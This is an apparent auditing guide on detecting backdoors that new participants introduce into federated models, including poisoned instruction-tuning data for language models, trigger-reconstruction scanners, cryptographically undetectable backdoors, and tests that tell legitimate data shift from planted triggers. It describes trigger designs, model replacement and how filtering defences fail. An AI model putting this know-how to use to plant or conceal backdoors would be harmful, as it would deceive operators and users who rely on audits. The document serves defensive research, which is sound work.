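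A small change is harder to establish. Suppose the merged model had given 457 safe answers, only 15 fewer than the reference. The same formula gives a fall of 2.9 ± 3.7 points, which is compatible with no change at all. But both models answered the same prompts, so the auditor can compare them prompt by prompt. If b prompts went from a safe answer to an unsafe one and c went the other way, the interval is

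(b − c)/n ± 1.96 √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 20 and c = 5, the fall is 2.9 ± 1.9 points, so the interval (1.0 to 4.8 points) now excludes zero.

When there are several answers to each prompt, the auditor should calculate each model's share of safe answers to that prompt, then subtract one share from the other. If these differences have mean d and standard deviation s, the interval is d ± 1.96 s/√n, where n is still the number of prompts. With five answers to each of 520 prompts, n is 520 rather than 2,600, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another and so aren't independent.

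The choice of scoring method can matter more than the width of the interval. When the number of malicious participants rose from zero to two, the share of safe answers fell by 30 points when scored with text patterns and by 55 when scored by the judge model. The auditor should use the same method for both models and read a sample of the answers, including some that the method scored as safe.

A clear fall in safety isn't proof of an attack either. When all ten participants were honest, the judge model rated 75.8 percent of answers as safe after training on one collection of conversations and 53.9 percent after training on another. Because even honest instruction tuning can weaken the original model's safe behaviour, the parallel model from the earlier section, built without the newcomers' updates, is a better reference here.

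### Poisoned data held by honest participants

A newcomer can also introduce a backdoor without knowing it. Many organisations train on public conversations, crowd-sourced answers or text from their own users, and an attacker can add examples to any of these. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studies what happens when every participant follows the rules but some of their data are poisoned.

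Ten participants trained adapters for two models with 7 billion weights each, using collections of factual questions. The backdoor's trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a set of meaningless letter pairs, and it made the model add an invitation to click a link. When 10 percent of the data was poisoned and spread across the participants, the backdoor worked on 93 to 99.5 percent of trigger inputs. With only 2 percent of the data poisoned, it still worked on more than 70 percent of trigger inputs, and accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed.

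With 10 percent poisoned data, the attack success rate rose from below 1 percent when one participant in ten was affected to above 60 percent when four were. Four hospitals that have all downloaded the same poisoned collection of medical conversations could therefore plant a backdoor that one hospital alone could not, so an operator should ask newcomers which outside datasets they use.

The researchers explain this by treating the backdoor as a signal that adds up when the server averages the updates. They subtract the unaffected participants' average update from the affected participants' average to estimate a backdoor direction. They then measure how much of the merged update lies along it:

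backdoor signal-to-noise ratio = (length of the part along the backdoor direction)² / (length of the rest)²

If the merged update moves the model 3 units in the backdoor direction and 4 units at right angles to it, the ratio of the squared movements is 9/16, or about 0.56. An auditor can't calculate this ratio without already knowing which participants are affected, but can learn from how it changed during training. It rose quickly, peaked and then declined. Once a model has learned the backdoor, the poisoned examples hardly change it, and updates from affected participants look like everyone else's. Screening that starts late in training may therefore find nothing, even though the model contains a working backdoor.

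Krum and FreqFed, two existing defences that filter updates, kept the attack success rate near zero when fewer than half the participants were affected. They failed above half because both rely on most updates being clean.

### Filtering the data before training

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, propose that participants find the poisoned examples themselves, before the first round. The method assumes that poisoned examples push the model in a similar direction, because they all teach it the same response. It has three steps:

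1. Each participant calculates how every one of its examples would change one small matrix of the adapter. It converts these changes into frequencies, much as audio software separates low notes from high ones, and groups similar examples. It sends the server only the average of its largest group.
2. The server groups these averages, discards the unusual ones and sends back the centre of the main group.
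3. Each participant adds this centre to its own examples and groups them again. It keeps the group that contains the centre and removes the rest.

The second step is meant to help participants whose data are mostly poisoned, because their own largest group would be the wrong one to keep. If the groups are too poorly separated, a participant keeps all its data.

In the main experiments, 10 percent of each of the 25 participants' data was poisoned. The researchers tested four collections of questions with each of four kinds of trigger, including a biblical writing style. Without a defence, the backdoor worked on more than 75 percent of trigger inputs in 14 of the 16 combinations. With FreqFed, it still worked on more than 90 percent in 13 combinations, which is expected when every participant is affected. ProtegoFed found 92 to 100 percent of the poisoned examples and reduced the backdoor's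 success rate to zero in all 16 combinations.

Filtering also removes some clean examples. In the weakest of the 16 results, about a quarter of the removed examples were clean, or roughly 3 percent of all the clean data. When the share of poisoned data varied widely between participants, up to about half of the removed examples were clean. With no poisoned data, filtering lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. A participant with unusual data could lose more than these averages suggest, so the operator should ask each participant how many examples it removed and from which topics.

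Participants who join late can filter their data against the existing centre within seconds, but the server can't check that they did, and a malicious participant can skip the step. When 40 percent of participants were malicious, the honest ones still found over 99 percent of their poisoned examples, yet the backdoor worked on about 40 percent of trigger inputs. Adding FreqFed reduced that rate to zero.

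All of the main tests used one fixed response, the invitation to click on a link. When the researchers linked one trigger to four different responses, ProtegoFed found only 62 percent of the poisoned examples, although that backdoor hardly worked even without a defence. So it is hard to say how well the method would find examples that teach a model to write insecure code, where every answer is different.

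### Reconstructing trigger phrases

The results on safety training, poisoned data and ProtegoFed come from simulated federations. The methods below for finding an unknown trigger were all tested on models trained by one party.

The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) starts from what the model has memorised, whereas the search for image triggers gradually adjusts an input. It prompts the model with only the special markers of its chat format, which tends to make the model repeat fragments of its training text. Backdoored models repeat their poisoned examples especially often, sometimes including the trigger.

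The scanner then scores suspicious pieces of this text as possible triggers. A real trigger draws the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output much less random. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase. The scanner needs the model's weights but no further training.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the scanner's results on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 poisoned models (88 percent) in which the backdoor produced a fixed response. It recovered a working trigger for most of the six models that wrote insecure code, and it flagged none of the 13 clean models. By the earlier formula for tests without failures, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 21 percent.

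The approach is less promising when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model wrote freely had anything to do with the backdoor. The researchers tested the idea behind the scanner, not the complete scanner, but a search through memorised text is unlikely to find a trigger that hardly ever appears in it.

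An auditor who has a trusted reference model can also look for the trigger in the weights. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) subtracts the reference model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary. Any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, so the method compares each score with the scores from a few clean fine-tuned models and selects the token that stands out most as the candidate trigger.

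That token was part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors, and a version of the test designed to detect backdoors flagged none of the six clean models. However, the models had only about 360 million weights, and an attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor. Khilar also cites studies of LoRA adapters in which detection from the weights alone was perfect for a model with 1.5 billion weights. For a model with 7 billion, the AUC fell to 0.65, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

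An auditor who can see only a model's answers can do much less. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested two simple methods on six poisoned models. Feeding each answer back in as the next prompt revealed a trigger in 2.2 percent of attempts and succeeded at least once on five of the models. Repeating the same prompt revealed a trigger in 0.8 percent of attempts, with every success on the same model, but raised no false alarms in 1,200 attempts on clean models. These methods need little enough computation that an auditor can make thousands of attempts, but failing to find a trigger is only weak evidence that a model has none.

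A candidate trigger doesn't have to look like a phrase that anyone would plant. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), most of the recovered triggers were garbled strings unrelated to the real ones. On 712 harmful questions, their average success rate was less than 5 percent lower than that of the real triggers.

The auditor should therefore judge a candidate by its effect. In one comparison of scanning methods, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) measures this effect as the share of ordinary prompts on which adding the recovered trigger produces the suspected response. The auditor can calculate the same share for the reference model. Some garbled strings can make a clean model misbehave too, so only a large difference between the two models suggests that something entered with the merge.

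All of these searches work with secure aggregation, but their detection rates may differ in a federation. Microsoft's scanner relies on memorised examples, and averaging one participant's adapter with many others could weaken the model's memory of that participant's poisoned text while leaving the backdoor usable. An operator can test this in a small trial federation by planting a harmless phrase in one or more participants' data and checking whether the scanner recovers it from the merged model.

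## Why a legitimate shift and a backdoor can look the same

When the merged model behaves differently from its reference, the auditor has to decide whether the newcomer planted a backdoor or contributed different data. An honest participant, such as a hospital, can change a model in much the same way as an attacker, so the auditor may not be able to tell which happened from the difference alone.

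### Three kinds of shift

Consider a network of hospitals whose shared model looks at scans and classifies tumours as early or late stage. Write x for a scan and y for the correct stage. The joint distribution of scans and stages can be split in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Here p(x) describes what the scans look like, p(y) is how common each stage is, and p(y | x) is how likely each stage is for a given scan. A new hospital can differ from the others in any of these.

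If the new hospital uses a different scanner, its images may be grainier, but a radiologist would still assign each tumour the same stage. This changes p(x) but not p(y | x). The merged model should get better at grainy scans and perform about as well as before on the rest.

If the new hospital sees sicker patients, the mix of stages, p(y), changes, but scans of each stage look the same as elsewhere. Suppose 20 percent of cases at the established hospitals are late stage, compared with 70 percent at the new one, and the new hospital supplies a tenth of the training data. The overall late-stage share then rises from 20 to 25 percent. Suppose also that a borderline scan has features three times as common in late-stage tumours as in early-stage ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is late stage rise from 3 × 0.20/0.80 = 0.75 to 3 × 0.25/0.75 = 1, so the probability rises from 43 to 50 percent.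 The merged model should therefore label a few more borderline scans as late stage at every hospital, while clear cases keep their labels.

Finally, the new hospital may follow a different staging rule and call some tumours late stage that the others call early. This changes p(y | x). A model that learns from all the data should arrive at

p_merged(y | x) = w(x) p_new(y | x) + (1 − w(x)) p_old(y | x)

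where w(x) is the newcomer's share of the training scans that look like x. Suppose the hospitals disagree about tumours between 4 and 5 cm. If the newcomer supplies 10 percent of these scans, the model gives them a 10 percent chance of being late stage and still answers "early". If it supplies 60 percent, the answer becomes "late" for every hospital's patients.

The same formula describes a backdoor. The attacker adds scans containing a trigger and gives them the label it wants. Honest hospitals have almost no such scans, so w(x) is close to 1 and the model adopts the attacker's label. The attacker can label all its other scans correctly, so the model's behaviour on scans without the trigger doesn't change.

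An honest hospital can produce this pattern too. Suppose its scanner prints a small logo in the corner of every image, and 95 percent of its patients have late-stage tumours. No other hospital's scans have the logo, so the model may learn to predict "late stage" whenever the logo is present. Adding the logo to a scan could then change the diagnosis, and a search for small triggers could find the logo, even though nobody has attacked the model.

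### Slow drift and abrupt attacks

Guidance from Australia's national cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2025), and US, New Zealand and UK agencies offers a simple rule for telling natural drift from an attack. A gradual change in a system's performance is more likely to be drift, while an abrupt and dramatic change is more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want quick and large effects.

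The guidance concerns changes in the data that a deployed AI system receives, and mentions federated learning only as a way to protect privacy. It does not discuss new participants, so applying the rule to them is an inference. Used this way, the rule can lead an auditor to mistake a legitimate shift for a backdoor, or a backdoor for a legitimate shift.

An honest hospital that joins with a new scanner, sicker patients and its own staging criteria changes the training data from one round to the next. The rule would classify this change as a likely attack, yet the guidance's own examples of drift include sudden changes. In one, a data feed switches from miles to kilometres. In another, a company merger changes employees' patterns of access, which a security system might mistake for a threat.

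A patient attacker can change the model slowly, which the rule would treat as drift. For example, the backdoor that Perifanis and Pavlidis planted through poisoned data took dozens of rounds to build up. Even a fast attack may not look abrupt. Model replacement plants a backdoor in one round, but the sudden change is in the model's answers to trigger inputs, and the auditor doesn't have those inputs.

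How strongly an abrupt change points to an attack depends on how often honest participants cause one. Suppose 1 participant in 100 is malicious, and 80 percent of attackers cause an abrupt change. If only 5 percent of honest established participants do so, the probability that the participant behind an abrupt change is malicious is

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 14 percent.

If 60 percent of honest newcomers cause an abrupt change, the probability that a newcomer who causes one has planted a backdoor is only 1.3 percent, barely higher than before the auditor saw the change. Treating abrupt changes as suspicious is therefore more useful in rounds when nobody has joined and no participant has changed its data sources.

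### Triggers as features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a naturally occurring feature, so the difficulty goes well beyond timing. The defender they consider has the whole training set and wants to find the poisoned examples in it. The auditor of a federated model has access to much less.

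Classical statistical methods for removing corrupted data assume that the clean data follow a known kind of distribution, so that corrupted points stand out. Nobody has such a description of photographs, so a backdoor can look like ordinary variation in the data. Khaddaj and colleagues demonstrated this by pasting computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The labels remained correct, and someone inspecting the altered pictures would have found only cats wearing hats. But when the researchers added a hat to a picture of something else, the trained model became more likely to call it a cat.

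A model can also have a natural backdoor, which it learns from data nobody tampered with. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary model label it "tennis ball". Earlier researchers found that antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10, where they make a model more likely to answer "deer". An auditor can show that adding such a feature changes the model's answer, but this doesn't show that anyone planned it.

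The argument rests on examples rather than a general proof, but they are enough to show that a test which flags every effective trigger will also flag natural ones. Every defence therefore needs some assumption to separate planted triggers from natural ones. The first two columns of the table give the assumptions that Khaddaj and colleagues found behind four families of defence, and a case in which each fails. The last column extends their analysis to newcomers.

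| Assumption | When it fails | How an honest newcomer could cause trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples look different from clean ones in the model's hidden layers | An attacker who knows the defence makes them look similar | Images from a new scanner may look different too |
| The trigger has a known form, such as a small patch | The trigger is a hat | A scanner's logo is also a small patch |
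| Training on poisoned examples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones | The poisoned examples have correct labels | Examples from a hospital with another staging rule may not help the other hospitals either |
| The features needed for good accuracy each appear in more examples than the attacker can poison | Some important features are rare | Only the newcomer has cases of a rare disease |

The planted-mark tests described earlier also wrongly flagged honest participants with unusual data.

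### When the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature as a yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a hat". They measure its strength using the model's margin on examples that have the feature. The margin is the model's score for the example's label minus its highest score for any other class.

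Let g_φ(k) be the average margin when the training set contains exactly k examples with the feature, not counting the one being tested. The strength of the feature is the gain from adding one more:

s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k)

If the average margin is 0.5 with ten examples and 0.8 with eleven, the strength at k = 10 is 0.3. A successful backdoor must have a low margin when the training set contains no poisoned examples and a high one when it contains all of them, so the margin must rise steeply somewhere in between. This shows that a backdoor is strong at some value of k, but not that every legitimate feature is weaker.

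The researchers tested the assumption on eight attacks on CIFAR-10. For each attack, they trained 100,000 models on random subsets of the data to estimate how every example affected the others. The estimated strength separated poisoned from clean images with an AUC of at least 0.97 for seven of the attacks, but only 0.61 for the eighth.

In that case, 5 percent of the images were poisoned and each model trained on half the data. The models saw enough poisoned images to learn the backdoor, so one more example made no difference. When each model trained on only 30 percent of the data, the AUC rose to 0.99. Even a highly effective backdoor can therefore have almost no measurable strength once the model has learned it.

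These figures come from a check that used the researchers' knowledge of which images they had poisoned. Their search method, which did not use that knowledge, had an AUC of 0.74 to 0.96. They then removed the images with the highest scores, usually the top 10 percent, and retrained the model. In all eight cases, it correctly classified 83 to 85 percent of images with the trigger, but its ordinary accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. When only 1.5 percent of the images were poisoned, at least 85 percent of the removed images were clean.

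A newcomer's data may be among the clean examples that such a method removes. Khaddaj and colleagues give a legitimate example of a strong feature, in which a few pictures of a rare dog breed quickly improve a model's accuracy on that breed. Data from the only hospital in a network that treats a rare cancer could have the same effect. If the cancer is a stronger feature than the backdoor, the assumption fails, and the method may remove the cancer cases and leave the poisoned ones.

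The paper answers this objection by arguing that a stronger feature would itself make a more effective trigger, so a defence has no reason to pick out the weaker one. That is reasonable if the aim is to find whatever could manipulate the model. But an operator deciding whether to keep a hospital's update needs to know which feature is legitimate. The method also needs all the training data in one place, so a federation couldn't run it as designed.

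### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors are undetectable even when the auditor knows exactly how honest training works. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company tampers with the training and keeps a secret key, which lets it make tiny changes to any application so that the model approves it.

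Let h be a model from honest training and h̃ one from tampered training. The backdoor is undetectable if every test that runs in a practical amount of time (formally, polynomial time) satisfies

|Pr(test flags h̃) − Pr(test flags h)| ≈ 0

The detection rate and the false alarm rate are almost equal, so a test that catches 90 percent of tampered models would also flag about 90 percent of clean ones.

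A backdoor is black-box undetectable if an auditor who can only send inputs and read the answers cannot detect it. One such construction works for any model and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The tampered model changes its answer only when part of the input is a valid signature. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the original and tampered models differ, so comparing a merged model's answers with those of a clean reference won't reveal the backdoor. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist, and much of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

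A white-box undetectable backdoor is hidden even from an auditor who has the model's weights and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors can be planted in two simple kinds of neural network, each with one hidden layer and random weights in the first layer. The trainer can follow the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. One proof assumes that certain lattice problems, such as finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid, are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar problems. The other proof assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, which is a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

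The attacker in these proofs trains the model, or at least controls its randomness. In a federation, that attacker would normally be the server or whoever supplied the starting model. A newcomer who contributes some of the updates has much less control. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that poisoned data alone could produce an undetectable backdoor, because existing statistical defences can probably find it.

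However, a newcomer can submit any numbers as its update, even ones that training on real data would never produce. If the server doesn't limit the size of updates, the newcomer could use model replacement to set nearly all the weights, which would put it in much the same position as the malicious trainer. The proofs don't show whether a participant with limited influence could plant an undetectable backdoor while others continue to train the model.

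The researchers suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several parties could generate them together so that no one party controls them. Hospitals could do this for the starting weights of a new model, but it wouldn't help with a pre-trained model downloaded from someone else.

### What results from 2026 change

Recent work has mostly extended what a malicious trainer can do. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, in a class of deeper networks, the trainer can plant a backdoor that is almost undetectable even to an auditor with white-box access and unlimited computing power. The trainer must control the randomness of the first layer, which stays fixed during training and compresses the input, and the later layers must meet strict conditions. The backdoor's key lets its holder find very different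 inputs that the model treats as nearly identical, which is not the same as forcing a chosen label.

Bogdanov and colleagues also report that, in the lattice-based construction from 2022, someone without the key can efficiently find misleading inputs at least as strong as those the key provides. The backdoor remains undetectable, but it gives the attacker less of an advantage than it seemed to.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to the kinds of pre-trained image classifiers people use in practice, for an attacker who controls the delivered weights. A federation that starts from a downloaded model is therefore more exposed than the 2022 proofs suggested.

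Attackers who can only poison data are more limited. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers the rule that decides which inputs activate the backdoor. If an attacker installs this rule by training a model on 10,000 labelled examples, a defender with 10,000 such examples of their own can run the same training and obtain a model that follows the same rule. The attacker can't use examples to install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

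Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger rule depended on the number in one secret position, the attackers' models followed it with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85 to 93 percent. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, neither group's models did better than guessing.

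This result could help an auditor after an incident, when the operator has collected examples that did and did not activate the backdoor. Before an incident, an auditor usually has no trigger examples. For triggers that required several phrases together, Kaneko used an existing search method to generate examples from the backdoored model. This worked for up to eight phrases, but with ten, most runs failed to reach 95 percent accuracy.

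The proof is about reconstructing a rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also assumes the secret reaches the model only through the labels, so it may apply to an honest hospital that trains on a poisoned download, but it doesn't apply to a malicious participant who changes the weights of its update directly.

The cryptographic assumptions behind the 2022 proofs also still appear to hold. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm is no faster for some other well-known hard problems, because translating them into 3-SAT makes them much larger. Its running time is still far longer than polynomial. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that on any input small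 enough to fit in a computer's memory, the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search. These points suggest that the result doesn't make undetectable backdoors detectable, but that is an inference, since they concern 3-SAT and not backdoors.

A more direct threat to the lattice assumption came in August, when Daniel Simon announced a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems. An update to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that three other researchers proved the algorithm can't work. The cryptographer Bernstein (2026) notes that a computer has checked their proof.

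### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Operators may sometimes be able to remove a backdoor that they can't detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gets 15 percent of sums wrong. To calculate x + y safely, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results.

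The random number hides the original question, so an error planted specifically at x + y does no harm. If errors are independent, all three answers are correct 0.85³ ≈ 61 percent of the time. The user can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common result, which is almost certain to be right.

The researchers proved that similar methods work for machine-learning models when the correct labels roughly follow certain simple mathematical rules, such as linear functions, polynomials or shallow decision trees. The methods need only the model's answers, not its weights. But the diagnosis of a scan probably doesn't follow such a simple rule, and there is no obvious way to split a scan into random ones whose diagnoses combine into the right answer. Hospitals that use different staging rules also disagree about what the right answer is.

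Choudhary and colleagues recommend more work on this approach, and Kaneko calls it the natural response when representative examples of the trigger aren't available. Neither extends the proofs to tasks like reading scans, so a hospital network can't yet rely on removal in place of an audit.

### What the auditor has to assume

Because no test can separate every legitimate shift from every backdoor, an audit's conclusion depends on its assumptions. The audit report should state:

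- who chose the starting model and its random numbers, and why the auditor trusts them;
- how many malicious participants the audit allows for, and how large an update each could submit;
- what access the auditor had, and which kinds of trigger the tests could have found;
- which changes the newcomer predicted before the merge, and what evidence supports the prediction;
- which features appear only in the newcomer's data, such as a rare cancer or a scanner's logo, and why the auditor considers them legitimate.

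For the hospital with sicker patients, the auditor might report that the increase in late-stage diagnoses matches the patient mix the hospital declared. The auditor should add that nobody has verified the declaration, and that the trigger search covered small patches but not features such as hats. The tests in the next section can replace some of these assumptions with evidence.

The report should also separate what the model does from why it does it. If a logo in the corner changes a diagnosis, the operator has to fix the model whether or not anyone planted the effect. Whether the hospital should stay in the network depends on intent. To judge intent, the auditor needs evidence from outside the model, such as the scanner's settings and the original patient records.

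## Tests that separate a legitimate shift from a backdoor

Suppose a network of hospitals trains a model to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. Two new hospitals join, and the merged model predicts pneumonia more often. Many of the X-rays with changed predictions show a small metal marker in one corner. The new hospitals may see more pneumonia, which would make this a legitimate shift. They may use the marker mainly on their sickest patients, so the model has learned to rely on it by accident. Or someone may have planted the marker as a trigger.

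These explanations predict different results in the six tests below. No single test is conclusive, because an honest hospital can change a model in much the same way as an attacker, but together the tests can make one explanation much more likely than the others. Researchers have evaluated the last test, which traces a behaviour to its contributors, in simulated federations. The others come from work on models with a single trainer or follow from basic probability, and nobody seems to have tested them for investigating a federated merge.

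### Run both models on the same inputs

The auditor first runs the last accepted model and the merged model on a fixed set of X-rays whose labels radiologists have checked. If the two models agree on this set, and the old model also predicts pneumonia more often on this month's patients, the increase is probably due to a change in the patients rather than in the model.

If the models disagree, the auditor looks at which answers changed and whether they became right or wrong. A legitimate shift should mostly affect borderline cases and correct some of the old model's mistakes on the new hospitals' patients. A shortcut or a backdoor should mostly affect X-rays with the marker. If 5 percent of the set has the marker, about 2 of 40 changed answers should involve it by chance, so the auditor should investigate the marker if 28 do.

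Two models from different rounds never agree completely, so the auditor has to decide how much difference to tolerate. *USAD* (2026) proposes a statistical test that raises an alarm only when two sets of data differ by more than an acceptable amount. In its experiment, the harmless data came from CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs similar to CIFAR-10, and the harmful data were pictures altered slightly to fool the model. The test caught all the harmful batches and raised false alarms on fewer than 10 percent of the harmless ones. An auditor could set a similar limit from earlier merges that proved harmless, but the experiment involved neither backdoors nor federated training.

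A range set before the newcomers joined may no longer be right. *IDEA* (2026) describes a backdoor alarm for AI agents that operate software by clicking on a screen. With a target false alarm rate of 1 percent, the alarm flagged 8 of 800 clean steps when the data for setting the threshold and the data for testing came from the same unusual source. The rate also stayed at or below the target when the screen was changed in six harmless ways. But according to *IDEA*, no guarantee holds once the test data change and the threshold doesn't, as happens when a hospital with a new scanner joins.

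This test can also miss a backdoor. If no established hospital uses the metal marker, the fixed set won't contain it, and both models may score equally well even if there is a backdoor.

### Predict the effect of the new label mix

Suppose pneumonia makes up 10 percent of the X-rays at the established hospitals and 40 percent at the new ones, which have a fifth of the weight in the merge. The overall share then rises to

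0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 16 percent.

If X-rays of each condition look the same at every hospital, Bayes' rule predicts how an ideal model should respond. The odds of pneumonia, p/(1 − p), should rise by the same factor for every X-ray. In log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), the rise is

ln(0.16/0.84) − ln(0.10/0.90) ≈ 0.54.

An X-ray that the old model gave a 30 percent chance of showing pneumonia should now get 42 percent, and one at 1 percent should get 1.7 percent. Only X-rays that were between about 37 and 50 percent should change from "no pneumonia" to "pneumonia". If an X-ray with the marker goes from 1 to 95 percent, its log-odds have risen by about 7.5, or 14 times the expected amount.

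The auditor can calculate this rise for every X-ray in the fixed set. A change in the label mix should give values that cluster around 0.54. A backdoor should leave most values near zero and produce a few very large ones. An attacker whose hospital really sees more pneumonia can cause both effects at once, so the auditor should subtract 0.54 from every value and look for X-rays that still stand out.

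Real models will scatter around the prediction, because their probabilities are imperfect and training is partly random. Recalibrating both models on the same data first helps. A general rise in predictions of one class doesn't rule out an attack. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that several kinds of backdoor made object detectors predict the attacker's chosen class more often even on clean pictures.

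The prediction also depends on the label mix that the newcomers declared. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives a way to estimate the mix from unlabelled data. Suppose the last accepted model outputs "pneumonia" for 90 percent of patients who have it and 10 percent of those who don't. If a share q of the new hospitals' patients have pneumonia, the model should output "pneumonia" for a fraction 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) of them. If the observed fraction is 42 percent, then q = (0.42 − 0.10)/0.80 = 40 percent, which matches the declared share.

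With more than two classes, the calculation becomes

q = C⁻¹ μ

where μ lists how often the model predicts each class on the new data. C is the confusion matrix, whose columns give the shares of each true class that receive each answer. The model doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated, but the matrix must be invertible.

*Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that inverting the matrix can magnify small errors. In the example above, a 1-percentage-point error in the 42 percent figure moves the estimate by 1.25 points. If the model had answered "pneumonia" for 55 percent of patients with pneumonia and 45 percent of those without, the same error would move the estimate by 10 points. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares this method with alternatives, including one that pulls the estimate towards no change and one that uses the model's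 full probabilities instead of only its final answers.

In a federation, participants can estimate their own label mix. In *Fed-ADE* (2026), the server calculates the confusion matrix and shares it, and each participant applies it to its own unlabelled data. The method is designed to adapt models to new conditions, not to audit them, and a dishonest participant could report false results. *Whispers of Data* (2025) describes how to infer a participant's label mix without its cooperation. The inferred shares of common labels almost matched the true ones on handwritten digits and facial expressions. But this is a privacy attack, so an operator shouldn't use it without the participant's consent.

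A different scanner can invalidate the calculation because it may make pneumonia look different at the new hospitals. A poor fit therefore shows that the label mix alone can't explain the change, but the cause may still be legitimate.

### Insert the suspected feature

The auditor next adds the marker to X-rays that don't have it, including ones of healthy lungs, and removes it from X-rays that do. If only the label mix has changed, the marker should make no difference. If the marker is a trigger, adding it should make the model label almost every X-ray "pneumonia", whatever else the picture shows. The test also needs a control, such as a plain square of the same size. If the marker changes the prediction to "pneumonia" on 180 of 200 healthy X-rays and the square does so on 6, the model is responding to the marker and not to the editing.

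If the auditor doesn't yet know which feature to insert, a natural candidate is one whose contribution to the model's performance rises sharply after the merge. *Explainable Federated Learning* (Jagtani, Ropinski and Kasneci) measures each feature's contribution in a federated model. This is easier with tabular data than with images, where the auditor may have to mask one region at a time.

A strong backdoor effect doesn't prove that anyone planted it. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined 56 models that nobody had attacked and found at least one natural backdoor in every one. Its detectors found 315 in total, while existing scanners found at most 65. The main cause was the composition of the training data, which also changes when a new participant joins.

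*EX-RAY* (2021) suggests a way to recognise some natural triggers. Pasting a junco's beak onto a picture of a hummingbird can make a model answer "junco", and the reverse swap also works, because beaks help to distinguish the two birds. *EX-RAY* treats a trigger as planted if its features differ from those that normally separate the two classes. By that rule, the metal marker looks planted because it has nothing to do with lungs. But a model that learned the marker from an honest hospital's sickest patients would give the same result, so the rule can't separate an accident from an attack.

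Estimates of how often natural backdoors cause false alarms vary widely. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, had several teams compete to find backdoored models. According to *EX-RAY*, up to 40 percent of the 552 clean models in its second round had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. The programme's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* counted clean models that the best detectors from at least half the teams misjudged. It found 2 of 72 in that round's test set, and 4 to 14 percent in nine of the other rounds. The two sources measure different things, since a good detector may correctly clear a model that has a natural backdoor.

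The misjudged models sometimes had similar training data. In the fifth round, half of them were trained on the same dataset, one of 11 in use, and the report could not establish whether the data caused weaknesses or were just unfamiliar to the detectors. A hospital with unusual data could raise false alarms for either reason. The auditor should therefore also test the last accepted model on inputs containing the marker, and attribute an effect to the merge only if it is new or much stronger.

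### Build the model with and without the newcomers

The parallel model described earlier, which leaves out the newcomers' updates, shows whether they caused the change. If the marker works on both models, the cause lies elsewhere. If it works only on the merged one, the auditor can merge the newcomers' updates at several weights and see how the effect grows. For the pneumonia example, a change in the label mix predicts the following:

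| Newcomers' weight | Overall share of pneumonia | Expected rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.5% | 0.16 |
| 10% | 13% | 0.30 |
| 20% | 16% | 0.54 |
| 40% | 22% | 0.93 |

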